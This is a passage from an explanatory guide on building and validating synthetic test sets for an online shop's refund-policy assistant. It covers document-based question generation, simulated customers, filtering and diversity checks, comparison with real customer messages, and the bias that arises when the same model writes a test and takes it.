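The policy doesn't cover faulty goods or postage, so many drafts on those topics can't be answered from it. The shop deliberately keeps 15 of these 49 drafts, because inventing conditions was the second most common fault in the pilot and an unanswerable question is a good way to provoke it. The assistant should reply that the policy doesn't cover the matter and that a colleague will look into it. A careless filter would also throw out messages that leave out the purchase date, even though the policy does settle that the assistant should ask for it.

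It is much harder to be sure that a question has no answer in a large collection of documents. Filice, Karnin and colleagues (2025) dropped unanswerable questions from one of the methods they tested in *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* because they couldn't guarantee that no document contained the answer.

Larger test sets need a model to do some of the filtering, and that model can be from the same family as the assistant. If the filtering model also counts from delivery, it may reject the most useful drafts as mistaken because they conflict with its interpretation of the rule. The shop should keep the rejected drafts and have someone read a sample.

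### Questions drawn from documents

A developer with a large set of documents can use them to generate test questions. A program picks a passage, a model writes a question that the passage answers, and the model or a second one writes the answer. A filter then removes bad pairs.

Filice and colleagues built their generator, DataMorgana, on this pattern and added control over who is asking and how. The developer describes categories of users and questions in plain language and gives each a probability. For every item, the program draws one category from each group and one document, and a model writes three candidate question-answer pairs. A filter checks that each pair fits the categories, that its question makes sense without the document, and that its answer is faithful to the document. If several pass, the program picks one at random. The prompt instructs the model to assume that users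 can't see the documents, which prevents questions such as "What does this section say about refunds?"

One group of categories controls how closely the question's wording matches the document's. This matters because a search step easily finds a passage that shares the question's words. "Can I get store credit?" shares a phrase with the shop's policy, while "Can you put the money towards something else?" does not. The organisers of a competition for retrieval systems used DataMorgana to write its unseen test set, with seven groups of question categories and four kinds of user, according to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025).

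Some questions should need two passages. Suppose the shop's delivery page says pre-ordered goods take five weeks to arrive. "If I pre-order the boots and they don't fit, can I get a refund?" needs both that page and the returns policy, because the policy's 30 days will have run out before the boots arrive. One team in the competition generated 100 questions for its own tests and based half of them on two documents (*UiS-IAI@LiveRAG*, 2025). It asked for comparisons between two things and questions about two aspects of one topic. *GRADE* (2025) grades the difficulty of such questions along two axes: the smallest number of reasoning steps that link question and answer, and the distance in meaning between the question and its supporting passages. The shop should also try answering each two-passage question from each passage alone, since a model can easily write a question that needs only one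 of them.

Ragas, the library with the Answer Accuracy score described earlier, is a current open-source test generator for retrieval applications. According to Ragas' *Testset Generation for RAG*, it first splits the documents into passages and extracts details from each, such as names and key phrases. It then links passages that share details to form a knowledge graph. It bases each question on either a single passage or several linked ones. Questions can be specific, asking for a fact, or abstract, asking for an interpretation. A model writes the question and the reference answer using the chosen passages and a specified length, style and persona.

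A Ragas tutorial applies this to an invented airline's policies, a task similar to the shop's. It defines a nervous first-time flyer, a frequent flyer and an angry business-class passenger, and uses GPT-4o-mini to generate ten questions. Three contain misspellings that look deliberate, such as "Wut". Two ask what to do about delayed baggage in slightly different words. Another asks what "Step 1: Check Fare Rules" is, a heading that a passenger is unlikely to know. Even a set this small needs the filters that the shop applied to its grid.

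Questions generated from documents also miss any topic the documents don't cover. The shop's documents don't cover faulty goods, so it would get no test questions about them, however often customers ask. Evidently AI, which sells evaluation tools, suggests in its guide to test data that developers also generate questions from a description of the users, without showing the model the documents.

### Rewriting seed questions

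A developer with even a few real questions can use a model to vary them. Evidently AI suggests rephrasing common questions, changing details and adding controlled distortions. The shop could rewrite the coat customer's message as a version full of typos, a vague one ("bought a coat a while back, want my money back") and a harder one in which she bought two coats on different days and wants to return both.

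Rewriting a message can change the correct reply. Misspelling the message doesn't, but the vague version omits the purchase date, so the correct reply is now to ask for it. In the harder version, each coat needs its own decision. The shop should record what each rewrite changed and update the answer key to match.

Rewriting real text also produces more varied text than writing from scratch. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite a dataset of real text to remove toxic content, and compared the result with model-invented conversations. The rewritten set was slightly more varied than the original, while the invented conversations formed several dense clusters. But rewrites cover only the subjects of the seeds, so the shop still needs its grid for situations that no customer has raised yet.

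### Simulated customers

Some mistakes appear only after several turns. For example, an assistant may correctly refuse a refund and then give in when the customer objects. Testing for these mistakes requires a simulated user, and building one means deciding its goal, the information it has and when it reveals that information.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how user simulation works in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Each task gives the simulator a written instruction with the customer's goal and constraints. The agent gets a database, tools and a policy to follow. The simulator and the agent exchange messages, and then code compares the final database with the expected one.

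*SimulatorArena* (2025) writes the simulator's next message as a draw from a probability distribution:

yₜ ∼ π( · | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model that plays the user, I is the information given to it, S describes how it writes, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The assistant has different information, so it has to ask for what it needs. In tests on maths tutoring and document writing, adding user profiles raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.61 to 0.77.

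For the coat, the shop could give the simulator this card:

> **Goal:** Get a full refund for an unworn coat.
>
> **Facts:** You ordered it 33 days ago. It arrived 26 days ago.
>
> **Rules:** Begin by saying only that you want to return a coat. Give the order date only if asked. If the assistant refuses a refund, object once that the parcel came late. Write short messages. Stop when you have a clear decision or after eight messages.

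The rules are there because models play customers who are unusually easy to deal with. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their details at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. A developer with many real chats can go beyond a card and fine-tune a model on them. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, had GPT-4o-mini write a role description for each side of about 88,000 real support conversations, then fine-tuned small models to play those roles. Human raters could hardly tell the best of these models from real customers, and they rated GPT-4o-mini, which was only prompted, as the least realistic.

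The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points between the Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulators. A shop that updates its simulator and its assistant in the same week won't know which update changed the pass rate.

### Making and checking the answer keys

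The safest answer key is one the shop works out before the question is written. The program that builds the grid has already chosen the dates, so a few more lines of code can apply the policy to them. A downloaded digital product gets "neither". Other goods in original condition get "refund" up to day 30 and "possible credit" after that. Someone who knows the policy writes this code once, so a model's tendency to count days from delivery can't affect the keys. Writing the code also exposes gaps in the policy. For example, the policy doesn't specify whether a customer who returns a worn coat on day 10 can have store credit, so the shop has to decide.

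The model may still drop or change a fact when it writes the message, so the shop has to check that each message contains the dates its key is based on.

A model usually writes the reference answers for questions drawn from documents, and these need the same checking as any other model-written answers. Evidently AI prefers that developers write most reference answers themselves or take them from a trusted source. A well-written question is little evidence that its reference answer is correct. Filice and colleagues checked about 200 of DataMorgana's questions by hand and found nearly all of them fluent and relevant, but they did only a preliminary review of the answers and left a proper study of their quality for later.

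Many generators have a model write each question and its answer together. This tends to produce questions that the model can already answer, and an assistant from the same model family will probably find them easy too. If the model does write a question it can't answer, the answer it supplies will be wrong and may look as convincing as the correct ones.

It helps to give the model a source document to write questions from. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) argues that turning a paragraph into a question is much easier than answering that question without the paragraph, so a model can write questions that it couldn't answer unaided. This helps the shop less, because its assistant also has the policy. The shop gains more by deciding the facts and the answer key first and having the model supply only the wording. Where that isn't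 possible, a second model or a person can answer each question from the documents without seeing the key, and someone can then review every answer that differs from the key.

### A benchmark from two prompts

In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) examined how well a developer can benchmark a model with only two prompts, one to generate the test and one to judge the answers. The generating prompt has slots for topic, subtopic, difficulty (from "easy" to "arguably impossible to answer"), style, length, and the writer's background and skill. A program fills the slots at random from lists that allow 9,832,320 combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a question and a reference answer in a single call, and code separates the two.

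The filtering is light. Claude gives each item a description and a safety score from 1 to 6, and fewer than 0.3% of items scored 3 or below. The published procedure does not check whether the reference answers are correct.

The researchers generated 500 items per task and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade the answers of up to 22 systems on a six-point scale. They compared the resulting rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They measured agreement by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Guessing would give about 0.5.

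| Language | Generated test | Average of standard benchmarks | Real Arena users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Chinese | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Korean | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The last column uses English questions from the Arena, machine-translated for the other languages, with the same judge grading the answers. These did better than the generated questions in every language except French. The standard benchmarks also did better than the generated test in English and Chinese when the researchers averaged the systems' ranks instead of their scores. But the English test cost about $5 to generate, compared with $500 for the set of Arena questions.

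The variety of the questions mattered more than their number. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 100 questions but by only 2.5 points between 100 and 500, while adding more slots to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 points. Adding a reference answer made little difference. That fits a test of general chat, where many answers are acceptable, but it wouldn't hold for a shop with a fixed refund rule.

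Pairwise accuracy measures only whether the systems are ranked in the right order. If every generated question were too easy, all the scores would rise, but the order could stay the same. The result therefore supports using generated questions to choose between two models for the assistant, but gives much less reason to believe that a 92% pass rate on those questions would hold on real ones.

### A pipeline with a filter at every step

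Sordo and colleagues put far more effort into filtering. In their pipeline, a person lists the types of question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes all the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores each output from 1 to 10, and an output needs at least 8 to pass.

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes topics of up to three words for each question type. The filter keeps those that are related to the type and make sense.
2. In each of 50 rounds, the program picks five topics at random and the model writes 50 instructions, which are questions or tasks. The filter scores their diversity, relevance, conciseness and correctness.
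3. If an instruction falls short, a model explains what is wrong and the writer tries again. The program discards it after a set number of failed attempts.
4. An optional step rewords the instructions so that models are more likely to fail, and keeps those that the filter rates as difficult enough.
5. The model writes the answers separately. They go through the same feedback loop, with completeness and safety among the criteria.
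6. A second optional step compares embeddings and removes pairs that are too similar to others.

Each run produced about 2,500 pairs. To test the result, the researchers imitated Mintaka, a question set written by people and professionally translated. They drew 1,500 pairs from each set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two models' answers from 1 to 10. A higher score means the questions were easier for the model.

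| Model and language | Mintaka | Generated | With similarity filter | With filter and harder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 8.17 | 9.43 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Italian | 8.00 | 8.91 | 8.86 | 8.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, English | 5.69 | not reported | 7.33 | 6.78 |
| Llama 2 13B, Italian | 4.28 | not reported | 4.51 | 4.35 |

The generated questions were easier in every case. With both optional steps, the average gap was 5.7% of the scale, or a little over half a point. Gemini's overall score on the English Mintaka questions is doubtful. It is reported as 8.17, but it should be the mean of three separate scores, which average 8.56. Using 8.56 would shrink the gap for Gemini on these questions from 0.57 to 0.18.

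On the English questions, the harder wording lowered Gemini's relevance score by 0.77 but its accuracy score by only 0.17. The reworded questions seem to have drawn the model off topic more than they exposed gaps in its knowledge. The shop's grid should include both confusing messages about easy returns and clear messages about difficult ones, because they test different things.

In Italian, machine translation of the English Mintaka questions came closer to the human-translated set than generation did for Gemini, at 8.23, and about as close for Llama, at 4.20. A firm that already has good questions in one language should try translating them before generating new ones. Gemini models wrote, filtered and judged the test, and one of them was also evaluated on it. Sordo and colleagues acknowledge that using models in every role could introduce biases that automatic scores miss, and they call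 for human review.

### Why asking for variety is not enough

DataMorgana's prompt includes an instruction to make the questions diverse and different from one another, but this can affect only the three candidates in the same call. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-5-mini write five exam questions at a time, starting afresh for each of 200 batches. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure for packaging ideas was 4%, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject. For questions about a three-sentence returns policy, the rate would probably be closer to 34% than to 4%.

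This happens because each call begins with the same prompt and no record of earlier output, so the model keeps returning to its most likely answers. Training narrows these further. People who rate models' replies tend to prefer familiar text, according to research cited in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). The same paper reports that specifying attributes such as style and length, as a grid does, increases variety, but not to the level of real data. A developer can also raise the temperature, which makes word choice more random, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this lowers quality. It also notes that ordinary generation seldom produces the rare and difficult cases where synthetic data is most useful.

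Lingo and Chhajer's program stores an embedding of every accepted item and rejects a new item if its cosine similarity to any stored item exceeds 0.85, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Before each batch, it also adds recent items, overused themes and neglected categories to the prompt. Rejecting near-duplicates alone brought the repetition between early and late batches to zero, but it produced less variety than the full method. On packaging ideas, a run with rejection alone ended with 9 clusters of similar ideas, compared with 18 for a run with the full method.

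The duplicate rate and the number of clusters both measure variety, but both depend on settings. The program rejected 131 ideas at a similarity limit of 0.80 and almost none at 0.95. When Lingo and Chhajer lowered the minimum cluster size from five ideas to three, plain prompting appeared more varied than their method. A simpler measure, ROUGE-2, counts the two-word sequences that pairs of questions share, but two questions can have the same meaning without sharing any words. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research showing that automatic measures capture differences in wording much better than differences in meaning.

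The shop can use its grid as a more direct measure by counting how many of the 72 cells still contain a question after filtering. It can then write more questions for the empty cells. It should also count how often each answer appears. If no refund is due in 100 of the 123 answer keys, an assistant that refuses every refund will get 81% of the refund decisions right.

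## Checking a synthetic test set against real use

The shop's 123 questions may cover its whole grid and still differ from what customers send. They may rank two prompts correctly, as Pombal and colleagues' generated tests mostly did with models, but give a pass rate far from the one on real messages. They may also miss faults that only real messages trigger.

### Rank agreement and absolute agreement

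Suppose the shop runs four versions of its assistant on the synthetic questions and on a sample of real messages:

| Version | Synthetic pass rate | Real pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% |
| B | 93% | 84% |
| C | 90% | 75% |
| D | 88% | 70% |

Four versions make six pairs. The two sets agree on the better version in five pairs and disagree about A and B. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank agreement, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs:

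(5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67

It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, uses the difference d between each version's two ranks. With n versions, it is

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8

The one disagreement is about which version to ship, even though both figures look respectable. There are also only four versions. Of their 24 possible orders, four agree with the real one on at least five of the six pairs, so a random order would do at least this well one time in six. Absolute agreement is poor because the synthetic pass rates are 9 to 18 points too high.

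### The first comparisons

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) measured both kinds of agreement in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. Six models from the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families each used a few real examples to write synthetic versions of six public datasets, then did the tasks on both the real and the synthetic data. The table shows four of the datasets, with results averaged over the six models that generated the data. The middle column is the mean squared difference between real and synthetic scores, which run from 0 to 1.

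| Task | Squared difference | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants, 7 options | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Recognising what an airline customer wants, 17 options | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Finding names in texts on literature | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Finding names in texts on politics | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. A developer using the ranking to choose a model for the airline task would therefore have chosen well, but the scores were typically off by about 24 points (a squared difference of 0.06). On the literature texts, the scores were almost right, but the order was much less reliable. Maheshwari and colleagues advise generating data with several models and averaging the results.

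In the same year, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, tried synthetic queries on 31 search systems that had entered a research competition. GPT-4 and T5, an older and smaller model, wrote 97 queries from randomly chosen passages, and professional assessors kept 31 of them. The researchers compared the resulting order of the systems with the order on 51 real queries whose results people had judged. Agreement depended heavily on who decided which passages were relevant to the synthetic queries:

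| Source of the relevance judgements | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Professional assessors | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 |
| Only the passage behind the query counts as relevant | 0.16 |

The last row matters to anyone who generates questions from documents. Several passages may answer a question, but a system gets no credit for finding one other than the passage the question was written from. GPT-4 often disagreed with the assessors about single passages (a kappa of 0.26), but those disagreements evidently changed the ranking little. The assessors had thrown out two thirds of the queries, so the good results don't carry over to an unfiltered set.

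All types of system scored higher on the synthetic collection than on the real one. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) used the same competition to estimate the sources of this increase. On a scale from 0 to 1, having GPT-4 write the query added about 0.06 to a system's score, and having GPT-4 judge the results added about 0.21. They also found a small bias toward systems built on the model that wrote the test, whereas the 2024 paper had found little or no such bias. They concluded that these biases could seriously distort absolute scores but probably mattered less for comparing systems.

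### Synthetic questions for retrieval applications

Whether a synthetic test set ranks systems in the same order as real questions can depend on what the developer is changing. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used four sets of about 100 human questions each, two of them public and two from assistants used at the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from each set's documents. In one experiment, the researchers kept the answering model fixed and varied whether the search step passed on one, five or ten passages. In the other, they kept the search step fixed and compared five answering models.

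For the search settings, synthetic and human questions mostly gave similar rankings. Kendall's tau averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by the word sequences they shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 when they used similarity of meaning. For the answering models, the rankings differed substantially, and some combinations of dataset and measure gave a negative tau. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the models differ in style, which makes their scores sensitive to a question's phrasing, and that the questions GPT-4o wrote may have suited it as an answering model. With only four or five systems in each ranking, they did not test for statistical significance. Still, a shop that gets similar rankings of search settings from synthetic and real messages shouldn't assume the same will hold when it compares models to buy.

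The synthetic questions also hid a retrieval problem. The first passage the search step returned was usually enough to answer them, but on most of the human sets, a system given only one passage did clearly worse.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) found larger differences with a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university. Kucia and Gawlik used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate questions from the faculty's web pages. Before the chatbot launched, they also asked students what information they had recently needed.

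| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Share that the three most-needed pages answer, among questions that a single page answers | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share with no single page to answer them | 0% | 49% |

A typical student question was "Timetable?". Nearly half of the students' questions needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. The generated set therefore did not test whether the chatbot would refuse or ask for clarification when it should.

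Kucia and Gawlik then compared how often three search setups returned the right page among the first five results, using the 165 student questions that had a right page.

| Search setup | Generated | Students' | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

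They describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but 54.5% and 52.7% of 165 questions are only three questions apart, so the two setups effectively tied on the students' questions. A tie still changes the decision, because the setup that won on generated questions takes eight times as long as the fastest one. The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the drop, since the keyword setup never scored below 82.4% in 1,000 random draws of 165 generated questions.

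The students' set has weaknesses too. A program that returned the five most requested pages for every question would score 54.5% on it, compared with 23.3% on the generated set, so the generated questions are a better test of whether the search step can find pages across the collection. The students may also have written more tersely in a survey than they would in a chat.

### Simulated users and real people

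Conversations are harder to check, because each message depends on the one before. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. It was lower than with people for four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions.

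The way simulators write helps explain the higher scores. Of GPT-4o's turns, 1.0% were short messages, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Telling the simulator about such differences does not reliably fix the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the findings made GPT-5-mini more human in some ways, but the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with people.

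τ-bench's automatic check of the database also disagreed with the people who had played the customers. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that it failed successful, and a third of those it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this may be the fault of the check, but customers aren't a perfect standard either. The coat customer would be delighted with a refund that the shop doesn't owe her.

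A simulator can match people's average success rate fairly closely and still be wrong about particular groups of tasks. *Lost in Simulation* selected 18 τ-bench shopping tasks on which a simulated customer had succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five runs, with three tasks at each level. The simulated average was therefore 50%, fairly close to the American participants' 45.2%. But the participants succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where the simulator had always failed, and in only 39.0% at those where it had succeeded in 60% of runs. Because each task had only five simulated runs, rerunning the simulator would probably have produced some of the gap on the tasks it had always failed.

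The agent's success rate also differed between groups of customers, which the average did not show. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate came from only 22 people.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would see many of the agent's mistakes but too few of the misunderstandings that arise when a customer leaves something out or misreads a reply.

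Neither study shows whether simulators rank competing agents correctly, since both compared people and simulators mainly with a single agent. *SimulatorArena* addresses this with 909 human conversations involving nine assistants. The user profiles brought its simulator closer to human ratings in both maths tutoring and document writing. In document writing, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents or less, compared with $5 to $7 for one with a person. However, GPT-4o had extracted the profiles from the same human conversations, so a developer without real conversations would get results closer to those of the plain simulator.

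*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a support agent at the digital bank Nubank, all of which had served real customers. It used 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations per version, and GPT-4.1-mini judged every conversation on five pass-or-fail criteria. The simulated scores correlated highly with the real ones, and their ranking of the four versions was closer to the real ranking than a simpler simulator's was.

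The bank then screened 29 configurations of a successor in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and tried the chosen model on live customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Four versions are again a small sample for a correlation, and staff of Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, co-wrote the paper. The live trial shows that the chosen model was better than the old one, but not whether the simulation rejected a better configuration.

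### Running the comparison

Once the assistant is live, the shop can make the comparison itself. It draws 150 opening messages at random from the past month, one per customer, and removes personal details. The draw is random because a sample of complaints would be harder than ordinary traffic. Someone who knows the policy writes an answer key for each message.

The shop then compares the messages with its synthetic questions on four points:

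- **Length.** It compares the median number of words and the share of very short messages.
- **Topic.** One person sorts both sets into the same topics, including those the policy doesn't cover.
- **Errors.** It counts typos, missing facts and mistaken beliefs about the rules.
- **Difficulty.** It runs the current assistant on both sets and compares pass rates within each topic.

A small classifier can find differences that nobody thought to count. Veyret and colleagues trained programs to tell real support conversations from generated ones, where 50% accuracy would mean that a program could find no difference. Even a simple program that counts short phrases identified GPT-4o-mini's conversations every time, and a developer can look up which phrases gave them away. But the best program also reached 97.7% accuracy on an even mix of real conversations and ones from the model that human raters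 could hardly tell from real customers. High accuracy proves that a difference exists, but someone still has to decide whether it affects the test. A model judge is no substitute here, because GPT-4o-mini rated its own simulated customers as more coherent than the real ones.

Finally, the shop runs at least two versions of the assistant on both sets, with the same evaluator. In multi-turn conversations it can't just replay the old messages, since customers wrote them in response to a different assistant. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The shop could ask staff to play twenty of its customer cards with each version.

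### When the two sets disagree

In an invented example, the shop rewrites its prompt to stop the assistant counting from delivery. The pass rate then rises from 83% to 88% on the synthetic questions but falls from 87% to 81% on the real messages.

The shop should first check whether chance could explain the fall. Of the 150 real messages, 3 got a better verdict and 11 got a worse one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 14 changes would split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The fall is therefore probably real, though a larger sample would settle it.

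Next, it checks whether the two sets contain a different mix of questions:

| Kind of question | Synthetic set | Real sample | Old prompt, synthetic passes | New prompt, synthetic passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the 30 days | 30 | 9 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Other matters the policy settles | 78 | 96 | 72 of 78 | 72 of 78 |
| Matters the policy doesn't cover | 15 | 45 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

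It can reweight the synthetic results by multiplying each pass rate by that kind's share of real messages. For the old prompt this gives

0.06 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.923 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.87

and for the new one 0.82. These are close to the real results, so the mix explains the disagreement. The new prompt fixes the deadline mistake but makes the assistant invent more rules about faulty goods and postage, which customers ask about far more often. The shop should correct that and run both sets again, rather than pick a winner between two flawed prompts.

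If reweighting had not closed the gap, the synthetic and real questions within a topic might differ, and the shop would need to read them side by side. For example, synthetic customers might always mention the purchase date when real ones don't. The shop could then rewrite some real messages as new test questions. If the questions looked alike, the answer keys or the evaluator might be at fault, and a person should grade the replies where the two sets' results differ.

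After changing the synthetic set, the shop needs a fresh sample of real messages to check it against, because the changes were fitted to the old sample. Until the synthetic set and the new sample agree, the shop should take its pass rate from the real messages. A pass rate of 87% on 150 real messages has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The shop should keep the synthetic set for rare faults, since a situation that comes up in 1% of messages has a 22% chance of not appearing in a sample of 150.

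### Before there are any real messages

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch. The shop can compare these with its synthetic questions by length, topic and whether the policy contains the answer, without writing answer keys. It may also have old emails to its support staff to compare, although people may write differently to a person than to a chatbot.

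Some checks don't need customers. The shop can remove the 30-day rule from the assistant's policy and run the test again. If the pass rate hardly changes, the test set can't detect the fault it most needs to find. The shop can also have a second model write another set from the same grid and see whether the same version scores better on both. If it does, the result is less likely to depend on how one model writes, but as Zhou and colleagues point out about simulators, this can't replace a check with people.

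To get a pass rate it could promise its managers, the shop still has to let the assistant answer a small share of real customers, with staff reading the replies before they go out.

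## Scores on tests written by the same model

Suppose the shop is choosing between two models for its assistant, and one of them wrote the test. That model has three possible advantages, even if a person checks every verdict. It may have written mostly about subjects it handles well, with few questions about those it handles badly, such as pre-orders. It may also have phrased the questions in a way that it interprets more reliably than the other model does. And if it wrote the answer keys, some of them will be wrong, and it may repeat those errors when it takes the test and be marked correct.

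### How wrong keys change a comparison

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 10 of the answer keys are wrong. Two systems take the test, one related to the model that wrote the keys and one unrelated, and each gives 76 answers that are actually correct.

| | Related system | Unrelated system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 90 questions with sound keys | 72 | 72 |
| Right answers to the 10 questions with wrong keys | 4 | 4 |
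| Right answers in total | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong keys repeated | 6 | 2 |
| Score | 78 | 74 |

A system gains a point each time it repeats a wrong answer from the key and loses one each time it gives a right answer that contradicts the key. The related system gains 6 and loses 4, so its score is 2 points too high. The unrelated system gains 2 and loses 4, so its score is 2 points too low.

Wrong keys can also lower an assistant's score when the assistant improves. Suppose all ten wrong keys count the return period from delivery, and the shop rewrites the related assistant's prompt so that the assistant gets all ten questions right. It now has 82 right answers instead of 76, but its score falls from 78 to 72.

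The 4-point gap between the systems depends on the questions having more than one possible wrong answer. If the only possible answers were "refund" and "no refund", all six wrong answers from each system would match the wrong keys, and both would score 78. The related system would then benefit from the wrong keys only if it got more of those ten questions wrong than its competitor did.

### How large the advantage is

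Maheshwari and colleagues also checked whether models score higher on data they generated themselves in their 2024 comparison of synthetic and real data. For each model, they calculated how far its score on its own data was above or below the average of all six models, then subtracted its average margin on data from the other models. The result, which they called the bias factor, ranged from −0.102 to +0.223 on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. For most models, it was positive on some datasets and negative on others.

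They concluded that smaller models tend to favour their own data and larger ones do not, but their figures only weakly support this. The smaller Mixtral model is the clearest case, but most of its average bias factor of 0.061 comes from a single dataset of tweets. Both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data than on other models' data, and GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

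*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a larger and more consistent effect by comparing model-generated tests with human-written ones. Seven models each generated a mathematics test and a language understanding test, and all seven took every test. The human-written tests were the established benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro.

Some tests are harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They defined self-bias as

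(own score ÷ reference average, on the model's own test) − (own score ÷ reference average, on the human-written test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written test, where the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.10. On the test it wrote itself, it scores 84% and the reference models average 70%, so its relative score is 1.20. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 7 percentage points to a model's score. The true effect may be larger for some models. A few did relatively badly on all the generated tests, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the models having seen the human-written questions during training. That would raise their scores on the human-written test and make their self-bias look smaller than it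 is.

The researchers then estimated each of the three advantages separately. For phrasing, they had each model reword the human-written questions and kept the human answer keys. For subjects, they started with each model's own questions. Having people reword these questions and write the keys would have cost too much, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. For wrong keys, they kept the human-written questions and had each model write the keys.

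| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From phrasing | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| From subjects | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Wrong keys as a share of the three parts | 67% | 80% |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap, and the percentages are shares of their sum. The share for wrong keys may be too high, because a model probably makes more mistakes writing keys for hard questions from people than for its own questions. The figure for subjects is the least certain because o3-mini can make mistakes too and is related to two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The figure for wrong keys doesn't depend on o3-mini, and it is so much larger than the others that the order is unlikely to change.

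This is good news for the shop. Its own code computes most of its answer keys from the dates, which removes the largest of the three advantages, though the two small ones remain.

### When the same model also judges

Many tests have no answer key because many answers would be acceptable. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied one such case, translation, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts for each language direction, using the test-writing prompt from Pombal and colleagues' benchmarking method. All three models then translated every text.

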